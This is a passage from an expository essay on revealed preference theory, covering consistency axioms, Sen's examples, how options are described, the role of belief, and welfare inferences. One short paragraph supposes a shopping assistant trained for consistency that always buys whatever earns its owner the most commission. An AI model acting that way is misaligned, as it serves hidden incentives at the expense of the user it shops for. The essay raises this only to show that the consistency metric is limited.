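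To detect milder versions, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices a mirror image with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about money and its probability should treat the two versions alike, so the combined record should be as consistent as the original. The mean index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This test relies on an assumption about what the participants had reason to want, which is not part of GARP.

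*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) gives another example, in which a shopper buys a larger bundle when prices are high and a smaller one when they are low. She satisfies GARP because, even at the low prices, the larger bundle cost more than she spent. Yet she could have saved money by buying the larger bundle when prices were low and the smaller one when they were high. GARP takes what she spent on each occasion as given, so it does not test how she divided her spending over time.

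Andrews proposes penalizing language models during training for falling short of a perfect index, but says explicitly that this would not make their objectives good. For example, a shopping assistant trained this way could score 1 by always buying whatever earned its owner the most commission.

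## How the options are described, and Sen's case against internal consistency

An economist has to decide which options count as the same before testing any axiom. The woman at the market, who bought less bread when it became cheaper, violated WARP only if a loaf in the first week and a loaf in the second are the same good. Suppose she took the low price as a sign that the bread was stale. Then, as she saw it, four fresh loaves and three cheeses were not available in the second week, and her purchases do not conflict. The recorded prices and quantities are consistent with either description.

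Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a simpler case, a diner who picks cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and soup over salad in cold. Most economists would readily add the weather to the description of the options, but to do that they have to know, or guess, why it matters to the diner.

### Sen's argument

Amartya Sen had worked out which properties make up WARP on finite menus, but he later rejected the idea of testing them on choices alone. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called that idea "essentially confused" and argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Economists had claimed the opposite for revealed preference theory. Ian Little wrote in 1949, in a line Sen liked to cite, that one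 can explain consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behavior" (quoted in Martins 2007, *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*).

The statements "it is raining here now" and "it is not raining here now" contradict each other whatever the speaker wants. Taking an apple on Monday and refusing one on Tuesday do not contradict each other in that way, because neither act is a statement. They conflict only under some assumption about what the person was trying to do. If he was trying to eat as many apples as he could, he failed on Tuesday, but if he was trying to eat one whenever he was hungry, he may have succeeded on both days.

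Sen's best-known case concerns a guest at a party who is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He would like the apple but takes a pear, because he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If the tray had held a second apple, he would have taken an apple. Suppose it would have been the one he passed over. He then chooses this apple from the larger tray but not from the smaller one. This violates property alpha, because he stops choosing an option when another is removed. It also violates WARP, because he takes a pear when he could have the apple and the apple when he could have a pear. Yet he isn't confused, because on both occasions he wants an apple if he can take one politely.

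In another of Sen's cases, a man invites a woman he barely knows to tea, and she would rather accept than go home. He then adds that they could also take cocaine together, and she goes home. Adding a third option has switched her choice from tea to home, so her choices violate alpha and WARP as well. She learned something about the man from the offer of cocaine, and she cares whom she has tea with.

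Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who retell this case with coffee and marijuana, point out that the menu affects the guest and the woman in different ways. The guest's rule against taking the last apple has to refer to what else is on the tray. The woman wants to avoid drug users whatever the menu is, and the menu only changed what she believed about her host.

The second pattern goes back to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), in which a restaurant customer orders fish when the waiter offers steak or fish. The waiter then returns and says there are also frogs' legs and snails. The customer switches to steak, because he thinks only good restaurants serve snails and bad ones ruin steak. Say he values a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a bad steak at 0. If he first thinks the chance of a good steak is 0.5, steak is worth 5 to him on average and he prefers fish. If the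 snails raise that chance to 0.8, steak is worth 8 and he prefers steak. His ranking of good steak, fish and bad steak never changes, so an economist can treat "steak" as a gamble whose odds depend on the menu.

That treatment does not work for the polite guest, who has learned nothing about apples. It also fails for another of Luce and Raiffa's characters, an arbitrator who cares how far each party falls short of the most it could have had. In a simplified version with money, she divides £10 between two people and wants their shortfalls to be equal. When every split is available, she gives them £5 each. If a rule then caps the first person's share at £6, she gives him £3 and the other person £7, so that each falls £3 short. Her choices violate alpha because she rejects the equal split while it is still available, even though she applies the same principle in both cases.

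Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, stresses that people like these can still be maximising. He quotes Sen's remark that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering" behind the decision. This is true of the guest, but the claim is weaker than it sounds, because any choice maximises some ordering of its menu, namely one with the chosen option at the top. An ordering that changes with the menu explains something only if there is also an account of how it changes. For the guest that account is a rule of manners, which an observer who saw only the trays and the fruit he took would have to guess.

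### Redescribing the options

The usual reply is that Sen has described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple when another remains. The guest ranks an apple that is not the last above a pear, and a pear above the last apple. Both times he chooses the available option that is highest on this single ranking, so his choices violate neither alpha nor WARP. Likewise, tea with a man who has just offered cocaine is a different option from tea with a man who has not.

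This reply is a good one in both cases, but the same reasoning could excuse any pattern of choice. An economist could describe every option by the entire menu it came from, such as "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Under this description, no two menus share an option, so there are no choices for WARP to compare. No menu contains another, so alpha never applies, and SARP's chains of choices cannot start. Even someone who chose from each new menu by throwing dice would satisfy all three conditions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that violating any of them has become logically impossible.

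They propose an intermediate way to describe the options. Let (x, A) stand for choosing option x from menu A. For each x, the economist groups (x, A) with (x, B) if the two acts do not differ in any feature that matters to the chooser's criterion, and counts each group as one option. Grouping all the pairs for x together gives back the original description, while giving every pair its own group leaves the axioms with no restrictions to place on choice. Most useful descriptions lie between these extremes.

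Suppose the guest faces three trays, with one, two and three apples, and several pears on each. He takes a pear from the first tray and an apple from the second. The table shows how WARP applies to these two choices, and what happens if he then takes a pear from the third tray.

| How the economist describes each fruit | Pear from first tray, apple from second | Pear from third tray as well |
|---|---|---|
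| By its kind | Violates WARP | Violates WARP |
| By its kind and whether it is the last of its kind | Satisfies WARP | Violates WARP |
| By its kind and everything else on the tray | Satisfies WARP | Satisfies WARP |

Only the middle description allows for his manners and still rules out some choices. For example, it rules out taking an apple when there are two apples but a pear when there are three, which manners would not explain.

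Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that if choices satisfy one of the axioms under the original description, they still satisfy it under any finer description of this kind. Refining the description can remove a violation but never creates one, so an economist who is determined to find her subjects consistent can always do so by describing the options more finely.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura suggested a different solution, which keeps the descriptions of the options as they are and removes any option the chooser's norms forbid. On their account, the tray with one apple counts as a menu of pears. But this makes manners absolute. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. He may take the last mango even though he would never take the last pear. He weighs rudeness against other things, so it belongs in the description of the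 option.

### Broome's limit on redescription

The philosopher John Broome looked for a principled limit on how finely options can be distinguished. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. These preferences seem circular. Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. His preferences then form a consistent ranking, with staying at home after turning down Rome at the top, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

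If anybody can give this kind of answer about any preferences, transitivity excludes nothing. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then succeeds if having avoided a challenge out of fear is a reason to think worse of staying at home. If it isn't, he has only three outcomes, and his preferences are irrational.

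Broome argued against a view associated with David Hume, that reason can require a person's preferences to fit together but cannot fault any one of them. He argued that this requirement is empty unless there is a limit on how outcomes can be redescribed. The limit he proposed forbids preferring one outcome to another when no difference between them justifies the preference, so under it reason does fault some individual preferences.

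A follower of Hume can reply that the description should include whatever the person cares about, justified or not. This keeps the axioms from becoming empty, since nobody cares about everything. The rule also seems better for predicting choices. Suppose a traveller prefers aisle seats to window seats but avoids row 13. An economist who decides that a row number cannot justify a preference must count all aisle seats as the same option. The traveller's choices will then look inconsistent, even though anyone who includes the row number can predict where she will sit.

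Neither rule works on choice data alone. An economist applying Broome's rule must judge which differences between options are good reasons, and two economists with identical records of Maurice's holidays could disagree about whether cowardice is one. The Humean rule requires facts about what the chooser cares about, which choices can only partly help establish. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who picks coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Her choice alone fits a liking for red cups just as well, but an experimenter could swap the cups and see whether she still picks coffee.

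An economist could run a similar test on the polite guest by leaving him alone with the tray. If he then eats the last apple, manners seem to explain why he left it when he was in company. But this test assumes that rudeness is the only difference between eating the apple in company and eating it alone. The guest may just dislike biting into apples in front of people. A further experiment could check that, but it would need a similar assumption. Choices can therefore help an economist decide between descriptions of the options once she has already accepted some description. Asking the guest would be quicker, but a strict revealed preference theorist does not admit his answer as evidence.

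### Coffee, tea and complete states of the world

The menu changes in all of Sen's cases. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, describes a woman whose menu stays the same. She drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks tea will make her less nervous. Both drinks are available on both days, so her choices violate WARP even if the description of each drink includes the full menu. To remove the violation, the economist has to include the meeting in the description.

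The assumption here is what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls context independence, which means that a person's preferences do not change from one context to another, and that whether she prefers x to y does not depend on what else is available. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that economists typically list only completeness and transitivity as axioms, although their use of the theory also relies on context independence. Taken literally, the assumption fails, because somebody may prefer bread to cereal when there is butter and cereal to bread when there is none.

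Hausman shows where the assumption leads with the example of a man choosing between one scoop of ice cream and two. His choice depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, has an upset stomach, is on a diet or might drip ice cream on his suit. So he has no context-independent preference between one scoop and two. He could have such a preference only between complete states of the world that are identical except for the number of scoops.

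No observer could collect choices between options described in that much detail. Suppose just ten yes-or-no circumstances affect the woman's choice of drink, such as whether she has a meeting and whether she slept well. They combine into 1,024 kinds of morning, but a year has only 365 mornings. Most kinds would never occur while anyone was watching, and many of the rest would occur only once. If the economist also adds the date to each description, no option ever comes up twice, so the record is certain to be consistent but cannot be used to predict what she will choose tomorrow.

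Coarse descriptions have the opposite fault. Beck supposes that an economist has watched the woman only on days without meetings. She always had coffee, so a utility function that places coffee above tea fits every observation. But it will give the wrong forecast on the first day she has a meeting. Her past choices don't reveal this because the circumstance that matters never varied.

Thoma uses the coffee-and-tea case to defend a behavioural interpretation of preference, arguing that people do not ordinarily have preferences over such finely described options. Hausman replies that their choices are no more finely described, since all the woman does is drink coffee one day and tea the next. For practical purposes, he treats context independence as an idealisation and refines the options only as far as the application requires. To predict her drinks, an economist might distinguish ordinary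 mornings from mornings when she needs to stay calm, and ignore everything else. He accepts that the prediction will sometimes fail, for example when she drinks tea on an ordinary morning because she has a sore throat.

This is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing the woman's reasons. A list of drinks records neither her meetings nor the colour of her socks, and an economist who knows why people avoid coffee when they are nervous will ask about the meetings first. Someone without that knowledge could search a long enough record for circumstances that go with tea, but would find some that matter and some that coincide with it by chance.

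### What remains of the axioms

Bossert and Suzumura concluded that their repair allows a "peaceful coexistence" between the theory and Sen's criticism. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, although their own framework includes that repair as a special case. They argue that an economist can redescribe the guest's options sensibly only if she knows which manners he cares about, so successful redescription confirms what Sen said. They are right, because Bossert and Suzumura's model needs a list of what the norms forbid on each menu, and the observed choices do not provide that list.

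Starting from preferences instead of choices does not help either. Testing whether a person's stated preferences are transitive still requires specifying the options being compared, and Maurice's holidays raise the same difficulty whether he chooses among them or only states his preferences.

The same problem affects anyone who treats the axioms only as predictions about behaviour, not as tests of rationality. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that choices that violate WARP refute the combined claim that the options are as the economist described them and that the person chooses consistently among them under that description. The violation doesn't show which part is false. Since people may have concerns that the economist hasn't thought of, she can never be sure that the chooser is inconsistent. She can conclude only that the choices are incoherent if her description is correct and complete.

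That conditional conclusion is still useful. In the mirror-image test of the Dutch budget experiment, for example, the researchers treated the two accounts as interchangeable and gave a reason for doing so. A participant who simply liked the colour blue could object to that description, but the stated reason shows a critic what to dispute. Most scientific tests rest on background assumptions, and Sen's argument does not make the axioms any less testable than other hypotheses.

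Sen's argument rules out Little's claim that behaviour alone is enough. His phrase "essentially confused" fits that claim well, but it would be unfair to apply it to an economist who says what she thinks her subjects care about and then tests whether they choose accordingly.

Sen's examples do not excuse every violation of consistency. They are persuasive because the reasons in them are familiar and apply well beyond the choices they explain. A guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness should usually leave the last biscuit too, and should take an apple when there are three. If he does neither, politeness probably does not explain his choice, and an economist who invents a new rule for each exception is again describing each option by the menu it appears on.

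## Why choice does not reveal preference without belief

An economist who has settled how to describe the options may still not know which one the chooser thought they were taking. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. On the usual definition, Sam has revealed a preference for wasabi over the other food on the table, but that would be a very poor guide to what she wants to eat.

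Hausman has made this kind of objection since 2000, when he called the notion of revealed preference unclear in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* and recommended abandoning it. He extended the criticism in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* and answered his critics in 2023. His arguments about belief, games and explanation are separate, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

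### The same choice from different beliefs

Suppose Sam's only other option is a breadstick. She will take the green paste if its expected value to her is higher than the breadstick's. The paste's expected value is the sum, over everything it might be, of what that thing is worth to her times how likely she thinks it is. The table lists four people who would all take the paste.

| Chance she gives to avocado | Value of avocado | Value of wasabi | Value of breadstick | Expected value of paste |
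|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | −20 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | −20 | 10 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | −5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The woman in the top row ranks avocado first, the breadstick second and wasabi last. The woman in the next row ranks them in the opposite order. An observer who saw only the spoon could not tell the two rankings apart.

If nothing is known about a person's beliefs, a single choice is consistent with any ranking of the possible outcomes of her acts, provided she is not indifferent between all of them. She chose correctly by that ranking if she believed that the act she chose would lead to the top outcome and that the other acts would lead to lower ones.

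A person can choose consistently while acting on a false belief, so consistent choices alone don't reveal what the person prefers. Experience corrects some false beliefs, but many are never tested. A man who buys a useless supplement every winter because he thinks it prevents colds could score perfectly on every measure of consistency. His purchases would fit a taste for the supplement just as well as a wish to avoid colds.

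People can also be wrong about which options are available. Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed.

Economists could overlook the role of belief for so long because revealed preference theory began with consumer choice. Models of consumer choice usually leave beliefs out, as Beck notes, because they assume that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. The woman at the market who left the cheese because she wrongly thought it had gone off does not fit that assumption. Other economic models include a utility function and a separate function for the probabilities a person assigns to events. In those models, the utility function alone does not determine a person's choices, so it can hardly be just a description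 of them.

Hausman accepts that choices reveal a person's preferences once the person's beliefs are known. But he points out that this is how people ordinarily interpret one another, and that it does not support the idea that choice *defines* preference. Learning what someone believes also requires assumptions about what they want. Even when Amy says "I believe that P", her words show what she believes only if she is trying to tell the truth. Economists can try to use bets to separate beliefs from preferences, but that requires further assumptions about how people bet.

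In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman (2016) thinks that Hausman concedes too much here. He imagines an investor who wants the highest return and believes that a soybean fund will deliver it, but who buys a different fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion. An economist who knew her belief and saw her purchase would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns. The correction is fair, but it hardly helps revealed preference theory, because it adds to what an observer must know before inferring a preference from a choice.

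### Outcomes that no player can choose between

A shopper who buys a loaf gets the loaf, but what a player in a game gets depends on the other players' moves as well as her own. Game theorists therefore need to know how each player ranks the possible outcomes, including those she cannot choose between. Hausman argues that if preferences are only choices, no such rankings exist and game theorists cannot define the game.

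In *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Lehtinen (2011) gives a small example with two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann moves left or right, Ben sees her move, and then he picks one of two outcomes.

| Ann's move | Ben's options | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

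If Ann goes left, Ben will pick A, because 4 is more than 3. If she goes right, he will pick C, because 3 is more than 2. Ann works this out, expects 2 from going left and 0 from going right, and goes left. Ben picks A and the game ends.

Ann likes B best, but an economist who inferred her preferences from her play would conclude that she prefers A. If her payoffs for A and B were swapped, so that she liked A best, going left would give her 3 and going right would still give her 0, so she would go left again. She plays the same way whichever of the two she prefers. She avoids going right because of how Ben ranks B and C, but he never gets to reveal that ranking because she never goes right.

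Offering the players the outcomes directly would reveal their preferences if A and B are sums of money, but it doesn't work in general, as Hausman shows with Darcy and Elizabeth from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose or stay silent. In Lehtinen's version, silence is worth 2 to each of them. If Darcy proposes and Elizabeth accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. She would refuse, so he stays silent. He most wants her to accept, but nobody can offer him a choice between her acceptance and her refusal, because an acceptance that he picked would not be her choice.

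The game theorist Ken Binmore is the best-known defender of the opposite view, and Lehtinen quotes him at length. Binmore's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk without knowing what the other will do. In this table, Adam's payoff comes first.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

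Binmore derives the payoffs from simpler choices that each player would make alone. If Adam would play Hawk knowing that Eve had played Dove, the theorist writes a larger number for Hawk than for Dove in that column. The theorist fills in the column for Eve playing Hawk in the same way. If Adam would play Hawk in both cases, Binmore concludes that he will play it without knowing Eve's move, since "a consistent player must choose a strongly dominant strategy", one that is better whatever the other player does.

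This is good methodology because it stops critics from adding motives after the theorist has written down the game. If Adam would feel guilty about playing Hawk against Eve's Dove, his guilt should already have lowered his payoff of 4, and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lehtinen accepts both this and Binmore's claim that rational players in a real Prisoner's Dilemma will play Hawk.

But the answers to Binmore's two questions reveal only that Adam prefers 4 to 3 and 2 to 1. The game is a dilemma because both players also prefer mutual Dove to mutual Hawk. If they both preferred mutual Hawk, they could still give the same answers, and there would be no dilemma. To reveal by choice which of these two outcomes he prefers, Adam would have to choose Eve's move as well as his own.

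Lehtinen also denies that "Adam plays Hawk" is true by definition. If Adam thinks the chance that Eve will play Dove is p, then Hawk gives him 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 on average and Dove gives him 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is, so Adam will play it if he maximises his expected payoff, which is a reasonable assumption but still an assumption. Binmore himself refuses to justify backward induction, the reasoning from the last move that Ann used, by defining payoffs from observed choices. He points out that any play would fit if theorists could fill in the payoffs after watching it.

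### Explaining a choice by a preference

A diner orders falafel, and someone explains her choice by saying that she prefers vegetarian food. If "prefers" only means "chooses", the explanation is that she chose the vegetarian dish because she chose it. Beck calls this the argument from causality. Economists use preferences to explain choices causally, and no event can cause itself.

Hausman also objects that such explanations would all be alike. Whatever David chose, the reason would be that he preferred it to the alternatives. An informative explanation includes what the diner wants from the dish and believes about it, for instance that she avoids meat and thinks falafel contains none. Someone who knew this could predict that she would change her order if she heard that the kitchen fries the falafel in lard.

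This matters for prediction. In an election, for example, people's votes depend largely on who they want to win, which no single voter gets to choose. How someone voted between candidates P and Q helps predict their vote between R and S only if it is evidence of what they think about R's and S's policies and personalities.

Binmore accepts the conclusion that Hausman finds absurd. He calls it a fallacy to say that Adam plays Hawk because Hawk has the higher utility, since the theorist gave Hawk the higher number because Adam would play it. He is right about the numbers, which only record a ranking. But as Lehtinen replies, that ranking may be a preference Adam already has, and that preference may still be why he plays Hawk.

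Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, gives a more ambitious answer. She argues that the objections about self-explanation and causation rely on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends the unificationist view, on which a theory explains by showing that many different facts follow from a few general patterns. This fits well with the philosopher Christopher Clarke's position, as Beck describes it. Clarke treats "preference" as a technical term for what a person would choose in certain circumstances, so a model of preferences describes how circumstances and choices are related.

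A shopper who always splits her money equally between two goods acts as if she were maximising x1·x2. Saying that today's basket is one instance of this pattern is informative, and it doesn't use the basket to explain itself. Vredenburgh therefore has a good answer to the charge of circularity.

A pattern in people's past choices is not enough to predict how they will respond to a policy meant to change their behaviour. For example, a government considering a health warning on bacon needs to know whether people buy it despite the risk or because they have never heard of the risk. Both groups might buy bacon in the same pattern until the warning appears.

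Some defenders have also tried to keep causal explanation, using an account on which X causes Y if an intervention that changed only X would change Y. Beck tests this with the example of a woman who prefers coffee to tea. Standard theory implies that she also prefers a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads to one that gives her tea on heads, with nothing on tails in either case. Suppose someone interferes with her hand so that she picks up the tea, and changes nothing else about her. We have no reason to expect her to switch to the tea gamble, because whatever made her like coffee is still there. Changing both choices would require changing their common cause, which a behaviourist about preference does not count as the preference.

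Behaviourists can say instead that the context causes the choice. Beck considers this more plausible and applies it to Cristina Bicchieri's analysis of social norms, which holds that people follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and think others expect them to. A behaviourist can translate this into the claim that people follow the norm in contexts where they have these expectations. But expectations are states of mind, and Guala objects that behaviourists who include beliefs in the context have brought back the kind of psychological concept they set out to eliminate.

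### Hausman's own account of preference

Hausman thinks that preferences in economics are *total subjective comparative evaluations*. An evaluation here is only a ranking that influences choice. It is comparative because it places one option above another, whereas a person can want something without comparing it with anything. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them. It is total because, apart from the person's beliefs and the limits on what they can do, everything that affects their choice does so through the ranking.

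Calling preferences total, as Hausman does, departs from everyday speech. A man who has promised to drive his uncle to hospital might say that he would prefer to stay in bed but has to go. In Hausman's sense he prefers to go, because his total ranking includes the promise, while his ranking by comfort alone is only partial. Hausman derives the claim that preferences are total from an assumption economists rely on, that someone who knows an option is available and prefers it to all the others will choose it. If her preferences left out her promises, a promise could lead her to choose something else, and the assumption would fail.

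A total ranking need not be careful or well informed. It can rest on a whim and change when the person thinks it over. The philosopher Erik Angner objected that Hausman's account commits economists to a psychology that cognitive science has largely refuted, in which people weigh countless considerations before reaching a verdict. Hausman replies that nobody has a complete ranking of everything and that economists are idealising. The idealisation can be reasonable when the choice is narrow, such as one between the last few cars on a shortlist.

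A version of Beck's complaint about triviality applies to his own account. If a preference includes everything relevant, people with true beliefs will almost by definition choose what they prefer. Beck admits that this explains little about any one choice. He replies that economists mostly explain large sets of choices, and that a ranking and beliefs that would produce a whole set of choices rule out many ways the person might be choosing.

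Suppose a commuter ranks arriving on time above saving £2. She should take the expensive train when she hears that the cheap one is late, and the cheap one when she hears that it is running normally. A habit of walking to platform 3 would produce some of these choices but not all. Describing her preference therefore conveys something about the process behind her choices, though not the details. A behaviourist could predict the same journeys, but could not say that the preference helps produce them.

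### The case for leaving psychology out

Thoma defends the behavioural view without claiming that minds are unobservable or unreal. She first points out that people choose out of habit, impulse or duty, and sometimes after weeks of deliberation, and that psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and other primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If the theory is only about consistent choice, it covers all of these cases, and economists don't have to wait for psychologists to agree. A forecaster who wants to know how petrol sales will respond to a tax may not need to know anything about drivers' psychology.

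Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantages. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of, much as people call a device a mousetrap because it catches mice. An economist can therefore say that drivers have preferences in their minds without saying how their minds work. This removes generality as a reason to prefer behaviourism, though it doesn't show that the forecaster needs to mention minds.

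Belief is the harder problem for Thoma. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts what she calls a "limited mentalism", the view that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe the options. On this view, Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and Tony chose from a menu without Pizza Vesuvio. A preference is still a choice, but a choice between options as the person saw them. Describing the options this way prevents the mistaken forecast about Sam's next dinner.

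Hausman objects that, on Thoma's account, Tony and Vincent made different choices even though they went to the same restaurant, and nobody could discover the difference by watching them. He adds that economists cannot find out what the two men believe without assuming something about what they want, so they must again rely on the mental preferences that Thoma excluded. He concedes that she could leave the study of beliefs to someone else.

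Beck objects to Thoma's rule for deciding which of a person's beliefs matter. Under that rule, the economist should include a feature in the description of an option if the person would choose differently when they believed the feature was absent. So it matters whether Sam thinks the paste is avocado, but not whether she thinks the bowl is Danish. Beck argues that the obvious explanation is that Sam's preferences respond to the avocado and not to the bowl, so Thoma is relying on facts about preferences while calling them something else.

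Beck is right that a mentalist would look for the same facts, but this doesn't refute Thoma. An economist can discover that the bowl makes no difference by changing what Sam believes about it, without needing to explain why it makes none. But the theory loses what originally made Samuelson's version attractive, because economists could no longer build it from prices and purchases alone.

Thoma leaves open whether preferences are the choices people actually make or those they would make. Hausman argues that actual choices can't define preferences, because they don't show what someone prefers between options he has never had to choose between. Suppose a man has never had a choice between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he doesn't prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast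 to bran flakes, but he also prefers bran flakes to toast.

That leaves what he *would* choose if he believed he could have either. But a disposition to choose, triggered by a belief, is what Hausman means by a mental preference. In his 2019 paper, Guala also treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, which is why no one can identify them from behaviour alone. But he denies that they must be mental. A committee, an animal or a robot can have such a disposition, though its cause will differ from the cause in a person. In a committee, it might be the voting rule.

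Hausman finds this compelling and now says that a mentalist view covers only human preferences. Guala's position therefore keeps much of the generality Thoma wanted while giving beliefs the role Hausman insisted on. For human choosers, the three no longer disagree about whether an observer needs to know what the chooser believes.

### What "preference" means and what choices are evidence for

Much of the remaining dispute conflates the question of how economists should define "preference" with the question of what evidence would show that a particular person ranks one thing above another in her own mind.

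Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Palaeobiologists use fossils as evidence for theories about how life evolved. An economist can likewise use only choice data and still make claims about people's minds. They were answering the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wanted to limit both the evidence and the content of economic theories to choices. Dietrich and List see no lasting reason to limit the evidence either. Other sciences accept new kinds of evidence as they become available, and economists could use what people say about their reasons.

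Dietrich and List also offer a positive argument for mentalism. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, which is why physicists believed in quarks and electrons that nobody could see directly. The best economic theories of individual decisions contain preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these are real. Dietrich and List count them as mental because they play the roles of mental states, with beliefs representing the world and preferences motivating action.

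The argument is valid, but it doesn't follow that a utility function is real just because it fits a person's choices. It may fit someone who has no such ranking in mind, like the shopper who splits her money equally out of boredom. Dietrich and List would say that an economist should then look for further evidence, such as the person's own account or her choices in a new situation. That is good advice, but it means the general argument for mentalism establishes very little about any particular person.

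Behaviourism survives most of these objections if it is only a convention about language. An economist can define "she prefers x to y" to mean only that she would choose x over y, given her beliefs, and a definition can't be refuted. Hausman allows economists to redefine "prefers" as long as they keep to the new meaning. They can probably do that when forecasting sales, but not in game theory, because Darcy must have a preference between outcomes that he could never choose between.

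The drawback of the convention is that it supplies no premise about what anybody wants. On the simplest version, "Sam prefers wasabi to breadsticks" is true, but it only describes what she ate. To conclude that she wants wasabi, we would also have to assume that she knew what was on the spoon, and she didn't. On Thoma's version, Sam prefers what she takes to be avocado, which is closer to describing what she wants. But this would be true even if she disliked avocado and ate it to please her host. An argument that moves from what Sam "prefers" in the economist's sense to what she likes therefore changes the meaning of the word.

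*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) illustrates the two senses with a man who joins a riot against the government. The claim that "his action reveals his preference" is a truism if it means that he would rather riot than not, but false if it means that he must want a new government, since he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. His neighbours could find out why he joined by asking what he thought would happen if he stayed at home, though he might not answer truthfully during a riot.

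## The step from preferred to better for the chooser

Knowing what a woman believed when she chose, and how she ranks the options in her own mind, does not settle whether the option she took was better for her. Economists often get from her choice to her welfare by a short argument about two bundles, x and y:

1. She chose x when she could have had y.
2. So she prefers x to y.
3. So x is better for her than y.

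The argument sounds like common sense because "prefers" fits both steps, but it fits them in different meanings.

| What "she prefers x to y" means | Does line 2 follow from line 1? | Does line 3 follow from line 2? |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses x over y | Yes, by definition | No |
| She ranks x above y in her own mind | Only with premises about her beliefs | Only with premises about her aims, knowledge and judgement |
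| x is better for her than y | No | Yes, by definition |

No single meaning of "prefers" makes both steps automatic. The argument seems to need no further premises only if the word means "chooses" in the step to line 2 and "is better off with" in the step from line 2, which is equivocation.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) was willing to define "preferred" either as "better for the chooser", since people ordinarily connect the two, or as "chosen", which he thought not too unnatural. He objected to economists who use both definitions at once, because they then seem to have established that people choose what is best for them. That is an empirical claim that could be false, and defining a word cannot show whether it is true.

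### Little's warning and the efficiency of markets

Ian Little claimed in a 1949 article that economists could explain consistent behaviour by behaviour alone. In the same article, he pointed out that "to prefer" can mean either to choose or to like better, and that choosing a thing is far from conclusive evidence of liking it better. He thought this ambiguity did not matter for the theory of prices, since prices depend on what people buy and not on how much they enjoy it.

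Welfare economics cannot avoid the question of whether what a person chooses is better for her. In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), Little proposed that economists speak of a person reaching a position she would choose, instead of one that gives her more satisfaction. But he also argued that words like "welfare" and "better off" both describe and express approval. An economist who calls the chosen position better for her is therefore making a value judgement, which cannot be derived from studying her purchases.

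Economists most often make the step when they judge markets. *Preference, Choice, and Rationality* (2009) describes the theory of preference as closely linked to claims about how well competitive markets serve welfare. The central claim is the first welfare theorem, which holds that the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

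In a simple version of the proof, people trade a fixed stock of bread and cheese at given prices, and each chooses the bundle she most prefers among those she can afford. Someone then proposes to divide the same stock differently, so that at least one person gets a bundle she prefers and nobody gets one she likes less.

Whoever prefers her new bundle could not have afforded it, or she would have bought it, so it costs more than her old one. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than that person's old one. If it did, she could have bought it and a little extra food, and she would have preferred that to what she bought. The new bundles together must therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same bread and cheese, so they must cost the same, and the proposed division is impossible.

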